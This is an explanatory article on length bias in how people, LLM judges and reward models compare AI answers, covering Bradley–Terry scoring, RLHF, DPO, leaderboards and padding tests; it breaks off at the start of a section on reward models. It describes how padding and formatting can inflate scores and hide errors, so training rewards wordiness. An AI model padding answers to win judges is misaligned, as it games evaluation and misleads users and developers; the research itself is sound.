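# Length bias in human and model judgments of AI responses

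## How judgments of AI answers are collected and used

Length bias is the tendency of people and automatic judges to choose the longer of two AI answers even when it is no more useful. It matters to developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they use very large numbers of these comparisons to train and rank their models. Researchers usually measure an answer's length in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. A token is about three quarters of an English word.

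Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much paracetamol (acetaminophen) a healthy adult can take in a day. One answer says in two sentences to take at most four grams in 24 hours, with at least four hours between doses. The other runs to five paragraphs. It explains how the drug can damage the liver, warns that many cold remedies also contain it, and adds a note about alcohol, but its fourth paragraph wrongly gives two hours as a safe gap between doses. A rater with a queue of such pairs has two minutes to choose between them, which is enough time to read both answers once but probably not to look anything up.

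### Who does the choosing

Her choice is a pairwise preference, a judgment that one of two answers to the same prompt (the text a user types) is better. Developers could instead ask people to write ideal answers for the AI system to copy. But doing that at scale is prohibitively expensive and mentally demanding, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), and people are often better at choosing between two texts than at writing one. However, the preferred answer only has to be better than the other one. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, and that sometimes both answers are wrong.

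Much of this judging is paid work, and Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular models. A developer typically hires a vendor, agrees with it on detailed written instructions, and receives the judgments in weekly batches. His example of a smaller contract lasts about six weeks and costs around $500,000. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, for example on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. An early project at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used an eight-point scale with no tie, but its researchers kept only which answer won when they trained on the data.

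Ordinary users supply preferences too. ChatGPT has sometimes shown people two answers side by side and asked which they like better. The best-known public source is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a free website that university researchers launched in 2023. A visitor types any prompt and reads the answers of two anonymous models. According to Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, the visitor then chooses one of four buttons (A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad) and sees the models' names only after voting. Arena's founders explain in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) that they ask only which answer is better because they could hardly hold a large crowd to one rubric, a written list of criteria to score one by one.

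By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people. The average answer was then 269 tokens long, so a voter comparing two answers had roughly 400 words to read. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site had collected more than three million votes by April 2025.

Human judgments cost money and take time, so developers leave much of the comparing to an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to compare or grade answers. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes LLM judges as a scalable way to approximate human preferences that would otherwise be very costly to obtain. In a typical set-up, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used 12 simulated "annotators", all running on OpenAI's models, to compare pairs of answers to 500 test prompts for each task, and reported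 a win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons that a model wins. Preference data also comes from sources other than raters, users and LLM judges. One dataset in the same study takes two answers to a technical question on the Stack Exchange forums and treats the one with more upvotes as preferred. Lambert notes that it is unknown how much of the training data for the latest AI models comes from people and how much from AI.

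### From choices to scores

To rank anything, or to train on the choices, developers need numbers. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that turns pairwise results into one strength score per competitor. People have used it to rank sports teams. It gives the probability that competitor A beats competitor B as

P(A beats B) = exp(sA) / (exp(sA) + exp(sB))

where sA and sB are the two scores and exp(s) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power s. If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, then exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, and A wins with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 11 and 10 also give 73%, and equal scores give 50%.

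In practice, analysts start with the recorded results and search for the scores that make those results most probable. If A beat B in 73 of 100 comparisons and there is no other evidence, the best-fitting gap between their scores is about 1.

The formula does not account for why A won. If two models give equally good answers, but voters' preference for longer answers adds 0.5 to the wordier model's score, that model will win 62% of the votes and the fitted scores will put it half a point ahead. Random carelessness among voters is less harmful because it shrinks the measured gap between models without favouring either. With a consistent preference for length, a hundred times as many votes would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong gap.

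### Three uses of the same record

The first use of the judgments is to train a reward model, which learns from pairwise preferences to give any answer a numerical score. The developer gives it a prompt with the winning and losing answers, puts the two scores into the Bradley–Terry formula, and adjusts the model to make the recorded result more probable. Suppose the model scores the short paracetamol answer at 2 and the long one at 1, but the rater chose the long one. The formula gave that outcome a probability of only 27%, so the adjustment raises the long answer's score and lowers the short answer's.

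Reward modelling relies on the Bradley-Terry formula much more heavily than a leaderboard does. In January 2024, models on Arena had about 8,000 votes each on average. Reward modelling compares single answers instead, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) stresses that each answer is usually compared only once. One vote gives very little information about an answer, so the reward model can only generalise from features that winning answers share across thousands of pairs. Accuracy may be such a feature, but a reward model would need knowledge of the subject to detect it, whereas any model can detect length from the text.

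Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains a language model to raise its score from the reward model. The language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Singhal and colleagues write the quantity that the algorithm tries to maximise as

R − λD

where R is the reward model's score, D measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, and λ sets the price of moving. The penalty discourages the language model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well.

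Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairwise preferences without a separate reward model. It uses the same Bradley–Terry formula but computes each answer's score from the language model's own probabilities. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability before training, multiplied by a constant. Training the model to make the recorded preferences more probable therefore raises the probability of the winning answer relative to the losing one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still covers DPO alongside the reward-model method.

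The last use of these judgments is to rank models on leaderboards. Arena fits Bradley–Terry scores to its votes and lists the models in order; earlier versions reported Elo ratings, as in chess. Automatic leaderboards don't use human voters. In AlpacaEval 2, for instance, an LLM judge compares each model's answers to 805 prompts with those of one fixed model, and the leaderboard reports a win rate adjusted for answer length.

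Leaderboards, reward models and DPO all start from the same record of winners and losers, so an error in the judgments affects all three. On a leaderboard, raters' preference for long answers raises the rank of a wordy model. In a reward model, that preference becomes part of what the score measures. RLHF can then make the bias worse, because it trains the language model to raise the score and may produce answers longer than any the raters compared. DPO trains the language model directly on the compared pairs, so the model learns the bias from them.

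Length bias is also hard to detect. A developer who trains on biased judgments and then tests the result with a judge that has the same bias will see an improvement whether or not there is one. Singhal and colleagues caution that their own simulated annotators may have length biases. Chen and colleagues warn that a different flaw, a shift over time in how strict voters are, would mislead providers who watch ratings for signs that a new release has got worse, buyers who choose from leaderboards, and developers who train on human judgments. Length bias can mislead the same groups.

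### Length preference and length bias

So far "leaning towards longer answers" has covered two things. A length preference is the tendency to choose the longer answer, whatever the reason. A length bias is a length preference that remains when the answers have the same useful content. If the rater chose the long paracetamol answer because its warning about cold remedies could prevent an accidental overdose, she showed a length preference, but her choice was defensible. If she would also have chosen a version that instead restated the question, apologised for not being a doctor and repeated its opening at the end, she has a length bias. Such text is padding, which is added text that gives the reader no new relevant information.

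The literature does not always distinguish length bias from a preference for longer answers. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), by researchers at Meta and New York University, uses "length bias" for any tendency of people or models to prefer longer answers in pairwise comparisons. Anyone can find a length preference by counting how often the longer answer wins, but establishing a length bias requires knowing what the answers contain. The difference matters to developers because correcting for length when there is only a preference could penalise a model for being more helpful.

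### Why a judge might choose the longer answer

One explanation for the preference for longer answers is that they contain more of what people want. A two-sentence reply about a medicine, for example, may be accurate but leave out what the asker most needed to hear. Singhal and colleagues say it may be legitimate to optimise for length because longer answers may be more informative. Lambert says that users often prefer longer, complete answers to terse ones, and he resists the idea that style is superficial and separate from information. If this explanation is right, the preference needs little or no correction.

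Whether an answer is complete depends on the situation. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* gives the example of a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, which could be answered in a few sentences, a few paragraphs or several pages. Someone listening to a voice assistant presumably wants a few sentences. When the prompt doesn't specify a length, the rater has to guess what the user wants, and her preference for a longer or shorter answer may partly reflect that guess.

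Another explanation is that judges use length as a shortcut for assessing quality. Lambert writes that longer answers can feel more thorough, helpful or trustworthy to people who judge them quickly. A rater may see five orderly paragraphs and infer that they were written with care. A reward model can learn the same shortcut because longer answers tended to win in its training pairs. Singhal and colleagues ask how far length is a meaningful feature and how far it is a spurious correlation that training exploits. If good answers do tend to be longer, a judge who relies on the shortcut will often be right, but will go wrong when a model learns to produce length without quality.

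The most worrying explanation is that length hides mistakes from the reader. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* suggests that longer answers are more likely to contain inaccuracies, and that human evaluators may miss them on challenging tasks. In the simple model of a vote that Chen and colleagues propose, a rater prefers the answer with the higher perceived quality, which depends on the answer, the task and how closely the rater scrutinises the answer. A mistake that the rater does not notice therefore does not lower the perceived quality. If she misses the two-hour gap in the fourth paragraph, the long answer gets full credit for its liver warning and is not penalised for its dangerous advice. Training on her choice would then reward the dangerous advice along with the warning.

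These explanations can all be true of the same pair. The long paracetamol answer contains more useful information, looks more careful, and has an error that its length makes easy to miss.

### How a study could tell them apart

All three explanations predict that longer answers will win, so records of votes and answer lengths are not enough to tell them apart. Researchers need to change one thing at a time. The most direct test is to pad an answer and ask judges to choose between the original and the padded version. Judges who care only about content should choose the padded version at most half the time, and less often if they mind the wasted time. If they choose it more than half the time, they are using length as a shortcut for judging quality. It is hard to make sure that the added text is only padding, because a restatement in simpler words is useless to an expert but may be what a beginner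 needs.

Testing whether length hides mistakes takes two measurements. First, fact-checkers count the false claims in long and short answers to the same prompts. An answer with four times as many claims, each as reliable as before, will have four times as many mistakes. Second, researchers plant known errors in answers of different lengths and measure the error detection rate, which is the share of answers known to contain an error that a checker marks as wrong. If long answers contain more errors and readers catch them just as reliably, the errors should count against those answers in the vote. The damage occurs when long answers contain more errors and readers are less likely to catch them.

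Researchers can also change the conditions of judgment to learn why raters prefer longer answers. If raters have twenty minutes and a search engine instead of two minutes and no search engine, those who wanted the extra information should still want it, but preferences that came from a hasty impression or a missed mistake should weaken. Adding a length limit to the prompt, such as 300 words or less, shows whether raters were only guessing how much the asker wanted. With reward models, researchers can also intervene in training. Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide to compare the scores of answers of similar length, and in another experiment they replaced the learned reward with a formula based only on length.

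A result for one kind of judge may not hold for another. LLM judges don't work under time pressure, so a model that can recall the correct dose of a drug may easily catch a dosing error that a hurried human rater misses. LLM judges may also be misled by padding that would not mislead a person.

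## What people's votes show about answer length

Length was already a problem in one of the early projects that trained language models on human comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI taught models to summarise Reddit posts. Paid raters chose the better of two summaries of each post. The researchers expected length to distort the results, so they kept only posts whose writers had summarised them in 24 to 48 tokens, or roughly 18 to 36 words. The models still learned to write longer summaries within that limit, because raters preferred them.

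To find out how much of the models' success came from length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from several inputs. It predicted which summary won from the system that wrote each summary and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. That logarithm is zero when two summaries are equally long, so setting it to zero gives the expected vote at equal length. The adjustment lowered the models' win rate against the Reddit users' own summaries by about five percentage points, and the larger model still won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of the larger model's lead over a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries.

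Stiennon and colleagues also looked at pairs in which one model had written both summaries, which removes differences between systems. For Reddit posts, raters chose the longer summary 54% to 57% of the time, barely above chance. For news articles, where the summaries were longer and varied more, raters chose the longer one 62% of the time. Two raters judging the same news summaries agreed only 67% of the time, so length predicted a rater's choice almost as well as a second rater's choice did.

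### Clinicians comparing doctors with a chatbot

The gap in length was much wider in a medical comparison three years later, in which a chatbot's replies averaged 211 words and physicians' replies averaged 52. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) drew 195 questions at random from a Reddit forum where verified doctors volunteer answers. In December 2022 they put each question to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Three licensed health professionals judged each pair without being told which reply was which, and they chose the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They rated 78.5% of the chatbot's replies good or very good, against 22.1% of the physicians'.

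The evaluators were all co-authors of the paper and were instructed to read the whole question and both replies. It is still hard to separate their opinion of the content from the effect of length. Ayers and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the longer physician replies, first those above the median length and then those above the 75th percentile. This narrows the length gap but doesn't close it. The middle half of the physicians' replies ran from 17 to 62 words and the overall average was 52, so the longest quarter can't have averaged more than about 174 words, well short of the chatbot's average.

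*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated the comparison with a large sample of online participants and again found higher ratings for the chatbot. The researchers also coded the content of the replies and found that the chatbot gave more biomedical information, more emotional support and more encouragement to follow up, and organised its replies more clearly. A patient could reasonably want all of that, and providing it takes words. But participants also rated replies as more empathetic when they believed a physician had written them, whoever the real author was, so the ratings did not depend on the text alone.

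### Votes in the middle of a conversation

Unlike the clinicians, who judged answers to other people's questions, the people in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) judged answers to their own. Scale, which supplies human-labelled data to AI developers, runs a chat application where registered users talk to a model of their choice. The application occasionally offers them a comparison, which they can decline before seeing any answers. If they accept, it shows an answer from their current model beside one from another model, with both names hidden. The user chooses left, right, both good or both bad, and the conversation continues from the winning answer.

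An answer that was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time and lost 20%, so roughly 13% of these pairs must have been ties. Scale counts a tie as half a win for each side, which brings the longer answer's share to about 73.5%. On the usual Elo scale, that equals a lead of around 180 points, while only 120 points separated the first and last of the 13 models on Scale's leaderboard in September 2025. However, gaps of 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, are presumably uncommon.

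Scale then tried to take length out of the ranking by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry formula. The probability that A beats B now depends on

sA − sB + g × d

where sA and sB are the models' scores as before, d is the number of tokens by which A's answer exceeds B's, and g is a weight that the analysts estimate from the votes along with the scores. If g is positive, the formula attributes part of a wordy model's success to its wordiness and gives it a lower score. Arena makes a similar adjustment, which it calls style control.

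Adjusting for length alone moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. The Gemini models wrote the longest answers on the site. OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 both rose from second to first. Models can share a rank when their scores are too close to separate. Scale also adjusted for formatting, such as headings and bold text, and for how long each answer took to load. With all three adjustments, GPT-5 Chat was alone in first and Gemini 2.5 Pro was still fourth.

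Most voters on Showdown were casual users. About 60% took part in three or fewer comparisons, and users with fewer than 20 comparisons supplied 95% of the votes, so a small group of enthusiasts can't account for the length preference. The voters' median age was 31, and almost nine in ten had a college degree. Coding made up 12.4% of the prompts and reasoning problems 4%, with conversation and general questions much more common, so the preference may not hold for technical work.

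### What else goes with a winning answer

Arena has released some of its votes, so outsiders can look for the same pattern. In a post on a personal website, Liu (2026) analysed a release of 140,000 votes, about 98,000 of which were usable. The analysis measured eleven surface features, including word count, bold text, bullet points and flattery, and ignored what the answers said. A model trained on these features ranked a random win above a random loss 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was by far the strongest predictor, and flattery made no detectable difference.

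Better models may write more, so word count could predict wins even if voters didn't care about length. Liu therefore looked separately at contests between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points. The weight on word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14, while paragraph structure and bullet points became more important. About three quarters of the apparent effect of length seems to have come from contests between models of unequal strength.

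That probably goes too far, because a model's win rate may already include a bonus for length. If voters do reward length, a wordy model with the same win rate as a terse one probably has weaker content. When voters compare the two, that weaker content counteracts the advantage of length, so word count looks less important than it is. The true effect could be anywhere between the two weights, and Liu's data can't narrow it down further.

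In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) looked at both the content and the form of winning answers. They pooled 1.3 million human preferences on about 300,000 questions that need several sentences of explanation. The preferences came from Arena, an earlier research dataset, and votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a comment counted as preferred if it scored higher than another comment despite being posted later. Many of the answers are therefore forum comments written by people. The researchers sampled 5,074 pairs, scored each answer on nine criteria with automatic tools, and fitted a logistic regression to part of the sample to see which criteria were associated with winning.

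Of the nine criteria, coherence had the largest weight (0.59), followed by completeness (0.41). Conciseness also had a positive weight (0.17), so people tended to favour answers that covered the question without filler. This is some evidence that people don't simply prefer longer answers. But the conciseness score measures the density of meaningful words in an answer, and none of the criteria is total length. Completeness may partly stand in for length, since a longer answer has more room to address everything.

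Factual accuracy had a weight of only 0.05. Voters may not notice errors or may not mind them, but the weight could also be small because the automatic fact-checker often made mistakes. Together, the nine criteria predicted 68% of people's choices, close to the 69% that GPT-4o predicted when Jahan and colleagues used it as an LLM judge.

### Why length might persuade a reader

In 1984, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published experiments on a version of this question. They studied how people respond to the number and quality of the arguments in a message, and how those responses change with how much the issue matters to the reader. Some readers received three arguments and others nine. According to Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, people who were apparently relying on a rule of thumb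 agreed more with the nine-argument message. They add that readers often need to assess a message carefully to tell strong arguments from weak ones, so argument quality should have little effect on people who use the rule of thumb.

Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, an explainer on Petty and Cacioppo's theory, lists the number of arguments among the cues that sway people who lack the motivation or ability to examine a message. The rater with two minutes to choose between the paracetamol answers fits that description. She can't check a dose from her desk, but she can quickly see that one answer makes two points and the other makes eight.

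Petty and Cacioppo's experiments apply only partly to these votes, because they measured agreement with a message, whereas a voter chooses between two answers. They also varied the number of arguments, while padding adds words without adding arguments. The experiments fit a preference for answers that seem to make more points better than they fit a preference for repetition. The theory predicts that the effect will weaken in readers who know the subject and care about the answer. The clinicians in the Ayers study knew the subject and still preferred the long replies, so they may have been responding to the extra content or the tone.

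### Do voters reward length over truth?

Surge AI claims that visitors to Arena skim for two seconds and click their favourite, and that the easiest ways to climb the leaderboard are to write longer answers and add bold headings, bullet points and emojis. The company sells human-labelled data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in discrediting free votes. It reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has almost twice the area. In another, the winning answer put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene, while the losing answer got it right.

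A 52% disagreement rate is high, even for a matter of taste. In the OpenAI summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues agreed with their own trained raters 77% of the time. But the 52% includes disagreements of every kind, and Surge's two examples show that wrong answers can win without showing that length was the reason. Surge's own explanation for the cake pan case is that the winning answer looked more confident.

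Other evidence suggests that voters do respond to ability. In a preliminary draft, *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) analyzed Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 and found that voters tend to prefer answers from models that do well on benchmarks, which are standard tests of knowledge and skill. Liu notes that the eleven style features left about 96% of the variation in votes unexplained, and takes this as a sign that quality matters. It is a weak sign, because careless votes also add to the unexplained variation.

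The best defence of voters comes from cases in which researchers went back and read the answers. In the news part of the OpenAI project, raters gave an average of 6.23 out of 7 to summaries that copied an article's first three sentences, and 5.54 to the news site's own highlights. The copied sentences were about 50% longer. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that they would have scored 5.68 at the shorter length, so length accounted for about four fifths of the gap.

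That looks like length bias. The researchers suspected a mistake and read a sample of 143 comparisons, including 20 in which a rater favoured the copied sentences by three points or more. In 13 of those 20, the highlights left out one of the article's key points, and in 10 they contained information that wasn't in the article. The researchers concluded that the raters had been reasonable. The longer text won partly because it left less out, which a regression on length could not have shown.

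### When people choose the shorter answer

People choose the shorter answer quite often. On Showdown, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival still won one time in five. In the OpenAI project, some raters made small edits to improve summaries, and other raters then compared the versions without knowing which one had been edited. They preferred the edited version 89% of the time when it was longer than the original and 76% of the time when it was shorter. The difference may reflect some preference for length, or it may be easier to improve a very short summary by adding to it.

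People sometimes ask for a short answer. Caoui allows tastes to vary with the prompt and finds that they differ considerably. For example, someone who asks for a concise Python script reveals a distaste for verbosity, while someone who asks for a detailed and structured plan for a trip to Paris shows a preference for lists or headings. A single average effect of length, like those Scale and Liu estimate, averages over people who want brevity and people who don't.

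Doctors' short answers can also do better than a chatbot's longer ones. *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about drug treatment, found that physicians outperformed ChatGPT although their median answer was 77 words long and the chatbot's was 186. But the evaluators could hardly have been blind, because when asked to identify the chatbot's answers, the least experienced evaluator got 69 of 70 right and the others got all 70. If they distrusted AI advice on medicines, they could have marked down answers they recognised. In the Ayers study, the researchers removed phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence", but the evaluators may still have recognised the chatbot's style.

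People also seem to favour longer answers less than some LLM judges do. In the sample from Jahan and colleagues, GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice 419 times. In 248 of those cases, people chose the shorter answer and GPT-4o chose the longer one. In the other 171, it was the other way round.

Clear instructions may remove much of the preference. In a later OpenAI project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), raters were told to judge how well each summary used its length. If one summary had 100 tokens and the other 200, for example, they had to say which made better use of its tokens. The researchers found that length then had no significant effect on raters' judgments of quality. They also capped the length of the summaries, so the instruction may not fully explain the result. Such an instruction is easy to give, but voters on Arena and Showdown get no comparable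 guidance.

### Length was not randomly assigned

In these studies, the models and physicians decided how much to write, so answer length was not randomized. Whatever led them to write more could also have affected the vote. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival may come from a weaker model, be a refusal, or have stopped halfway. Any of these would lose votes for reasons that have little to do with length.

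Statistical adjustment corrects only for factors that analysts measure. Scale AI found that users preferred answers that took longer to load, and suggests that users associate the wait with careful thought. Caoui found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply, were less popular than other models with the same benchmark scores, and he attributes this to their slowness. At least one of the two results is probably due to something other than waiting, although both explanations could be right because the analyses use different sites and measure waiting differently. Estimates of the effect of length could be wrong in the same way. Scale AI warns that unobserved factors could explain its results on style.

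*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compared models trained on AI judgments with models trained on human ones. Their summaries averaged 164 and 161 characters, against 132 for a model without that training. The researchers adjusted for length afterwards with a logistic regression, but caution that this assumes the regression has learned the true relationship between length and preference. They think training all the models to write summaries of similar length would be more principled.

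Adjusting for length can also overcorrect, because the weight g in Scale's formula combines any length bias with any real usefulness that comes with length. Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop from first to fourth therefore doesn't show whether its extra words were padding.

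## Tests of LLM judges and reward models on padded answers

In the voting data, models decided how much to write. A researcher testing an automatic judge can instead change the length of an answer herself. The question and the underlying answer stay the same, so a consistent preference must come from the change in length or from something that came with it.

### Padding an answer and cutting one

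To test for length bias, researchers usually pad a short answer, typically by having a language model expand it to several paragraphs without adding any facts. A judge that keeps choosing the padded version has a length bias.

A judge that doesn't choose the padded version is harder to interpret. It may have detected that the extra text adds nothing, but it may also favor short answers regardless of content, or choose more or less at random. So the researcher also tests the judge on a pair where the longer answer is better, made by cutting something the reader needs from a good answer, such as the four-hour gap between doses of paracetamol.

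| What the judge responds to | Padded version against original | Full version against cut version |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | Padded | Full |
| Content | Original, or a tie | Full |
| Brevity alone | Original | Cut |
| Nothing in particular | Either | Either |

A judge that favors length and a judge that weighs content will both choose a full answer over a cut one, so a cutting test alone can't reveal length bias. A judge that rejects a padded answer may be weighing content or may just prefer short answers. A researcher who runs both tests can tell all four cases apart if the padding adds nothing useful and the cut removes something that matters.

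### The first tests, in 2023

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues ran an early padding test on LLM judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). From models' answers to MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-part questions, they picked 23 that contained a numbered list. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then inserted the reworded items ahead of the original ones. An answer with five tips became one with ten, in which the first five repeated the last five.

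Anthropic's Claude-v1 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 each rated the repetitive version as better in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 did so in only two. All three judges always declared a tie when given two identical answers. They could therefore recognise an exact copy, but Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 usually treated a paraphrase as new material.

Twenty-three answers is a small sample, and saying everything twice is crude padding that a careful reader would spot. GPT-4 did well, but the test did not show how it judged ordinary answers. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), a paper about software for examining evaluation results, reanalysed the MT-Bench judgments that Zheng and colleagues released and found that answer length correlated strongly with win rate for both the GPT-4 judge and the human annotators. GPT-4 could therefore reject a repeated list and still choose longer answers in ordinary comparisons,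 perhaps because the stronger models in the set wrote more.

*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito et al., 2023) reported that GPT-4 preferred longer answers more than people did. This fits the later finding that GPT-4o chose the longer answer in most of its disagreements with human voters. But the answers in such comparisons also differ in content, so the results show a difference in length preference between people and the judge, not necessarily a bias in either.

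### Five judges on padded and cut answers

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five LLM judges on both padded and cut answers. For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote short and expanded answers to 50 questions about mathematics, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178, and the expansions were meant to add detail and elaboration but no new facts. For the cutting test, Soumik took 25 thorough answers averaging 485 words and kept about the first 40% of each, stopping at the end of a sentence. The judges could choose either version or declare a tie.

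Soumik scored each judge on the padding pairs as

b = P(chooses longer) − P(chooses shorter)

so a judge that always chose the longer text would get +1, one that always chose the shorter text would get −1, and one that always declared a tie would get 0. With 50 pairs, a score of +0.44 means that the judge chose the longer text 22 more times than the shorter one.

| Judge | Padding score, plain prompt | Padding score, elaborate prompt | Chose full answer over cut one, plain prompt |
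|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the plain prompt, Meta's Llama and the two Gemini models favoured the longer text, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude leaned slightly towards the shorter text. All five nearly always identified the complete answer in the cutting test. This matters most for GPT-4o and Claude, because it rules out random choice and a general preference for short answers as explanations for their results.

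These figures correct an earlier version of the paper, in which Soumik scored the judges by position, as if the longer text always came first. But the text meant to be the expansion was shorter than the original in 16 of the 50 pairs. In the revised paper, Soumik checks which text was longer before scoring each verdict. One of the paper's main claims still refers to a preference for the shorter text "across all models", which its own results contradict. That line is probably left over from the earlier version, and the table of results is the better source to quote.

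Soumik kept the 16 pairs in the corrected figures too. In those pairs the longer text was the original, so a judge that chose it wasn't choosing padding. This makes the scores a somewhat imprecise measure of how each judge treats filler.

The sample is also small. If a judge had no preference, chance alone would typically move its score by 0.10 to 0.14 in either direction, depending on how often it declared a tie. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are well beyond that. Claude's −0.12 is not, although the paper describes Claude as the opposite of the judges that favour length.

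The elaborate prompt had its largest effect on GPT-4o and Claude, the two judges that hadn't favoured length under the plain one. The judge had to score each answer on five criteria (accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning) and reason step by step before choosing. Soumik ran the prompt twice with the answers in swapped order and recorded a tie when the verdicts conflicted. With this prompt all five judges favoured the longer text. GPT-4o moved from −0.04 to +0.28, and most of the change came from the step-by-step reasoning, since a prompt with only that instruction moved it to +0.26.

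However, the elaborate prompt was the best one by the paper's main measure. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, it raised Claude's agreement with human choices from 58.0% to 69.5%. Soumik suggests that judges that reason at length may find the longer answer more thorough. According to *InspectorRAGet*, the human choices on MT-Bench correlate with length, so a prompt that brings a judge closer to those choices might also bring it closer to the human length preference. Soumik didn't test that explanation. None of the prompts he tried reduced the bias for all five judges.

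Formatting affected scores more than length did for every judge except Llama. When Soumik showed the judges the same content as plain prose and with headings, bullets and bold text, the scores for the formatted version were +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who compared 30 of the same pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Long answers usually have more formatting than short ones, so some of the apparent preference for length in ordinary comparisons may be a preference for formatting.

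### Twenty-one judges with almost no correlation

A larger study, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), seems to point the other way. The researchers tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found a "verbosity bias" below 0.011 in every judge, and advise people who validate LLM judges to stop treating length as a leading concern under standard pairwise instructions.

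Norman and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between each judge's verdicts on pairs of MT-Bench answers and the length of answer A minus the length of answer B. A Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when two quantities have no linear relationship. The highest value, for GPT-4o-mini, was 0.0103. Squaring it shows that the difference in length accounted for about 0.01% of the variation in that judge's verdicts.

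Despite its name, this measures a preference for length. The answers came from different models and differed in content, and nobody padded or cut them. A judge that rewarded filler could still produce a low correlation if the longer answers in the set were often worse. Norman and colleagues describe a sharp fall since 2023, but a correlation of 0.01 is hard to compare with the 91.3% failure rate found that year, because the two aren't on the same scale.

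All five of Soumik's judges were among the 21, and the two sets of results are difficult to reconcile. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest padding score, +0.44, but a correlation of 0.0011. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a padding score of +0.40 and a correlation of 0.0025. In 2024, the same benchmark had shown a strong link between length and winning for both people and GPT-4. The new judges agreed with about 80% to 85% of the human choices that were not ties, so one would expect them to show some of that link.

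The correlations are also closer to zero than chance would normally produce. Over 2,391 pairs, two unrelated quantities would typically show a correlation about 0.02 away from zero. All 21 judges' correlations were closer to zero than that, and 17 were within 0.005 of it. The judges saw the same pairs and often agreed, so these aren't 21 independent results, but the pattern is odd enough to justify checking the calculation. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. If the analysis reversed only the verdict or only the length difference for the second order, the two halves of the data would cancel out and leave correlations close to zero. There is no direct evidence that this happened. Norman and colleagues plan to release the individual verdicts, which would let others check.

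They used one set of instructions and one measure, and caution that the result "should not be interpreted as a universal claim that verbosity bias is solved". They also switched off or limited built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so that all the judges would work under similar conditions. In Soumik's tests, asking GPT-4o for step-by-step reasoning turned it from neutral to favouring length, so a bias would be most worth looking for with reasoning switched on.

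### Reward models marking school mathematics

Reward models are easier to test because they give each answer a numerical score, which a researcher can check against a known fact. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Mathematics answers suit this kind of test because a researcher can make them much longer without making them any more or less correct.

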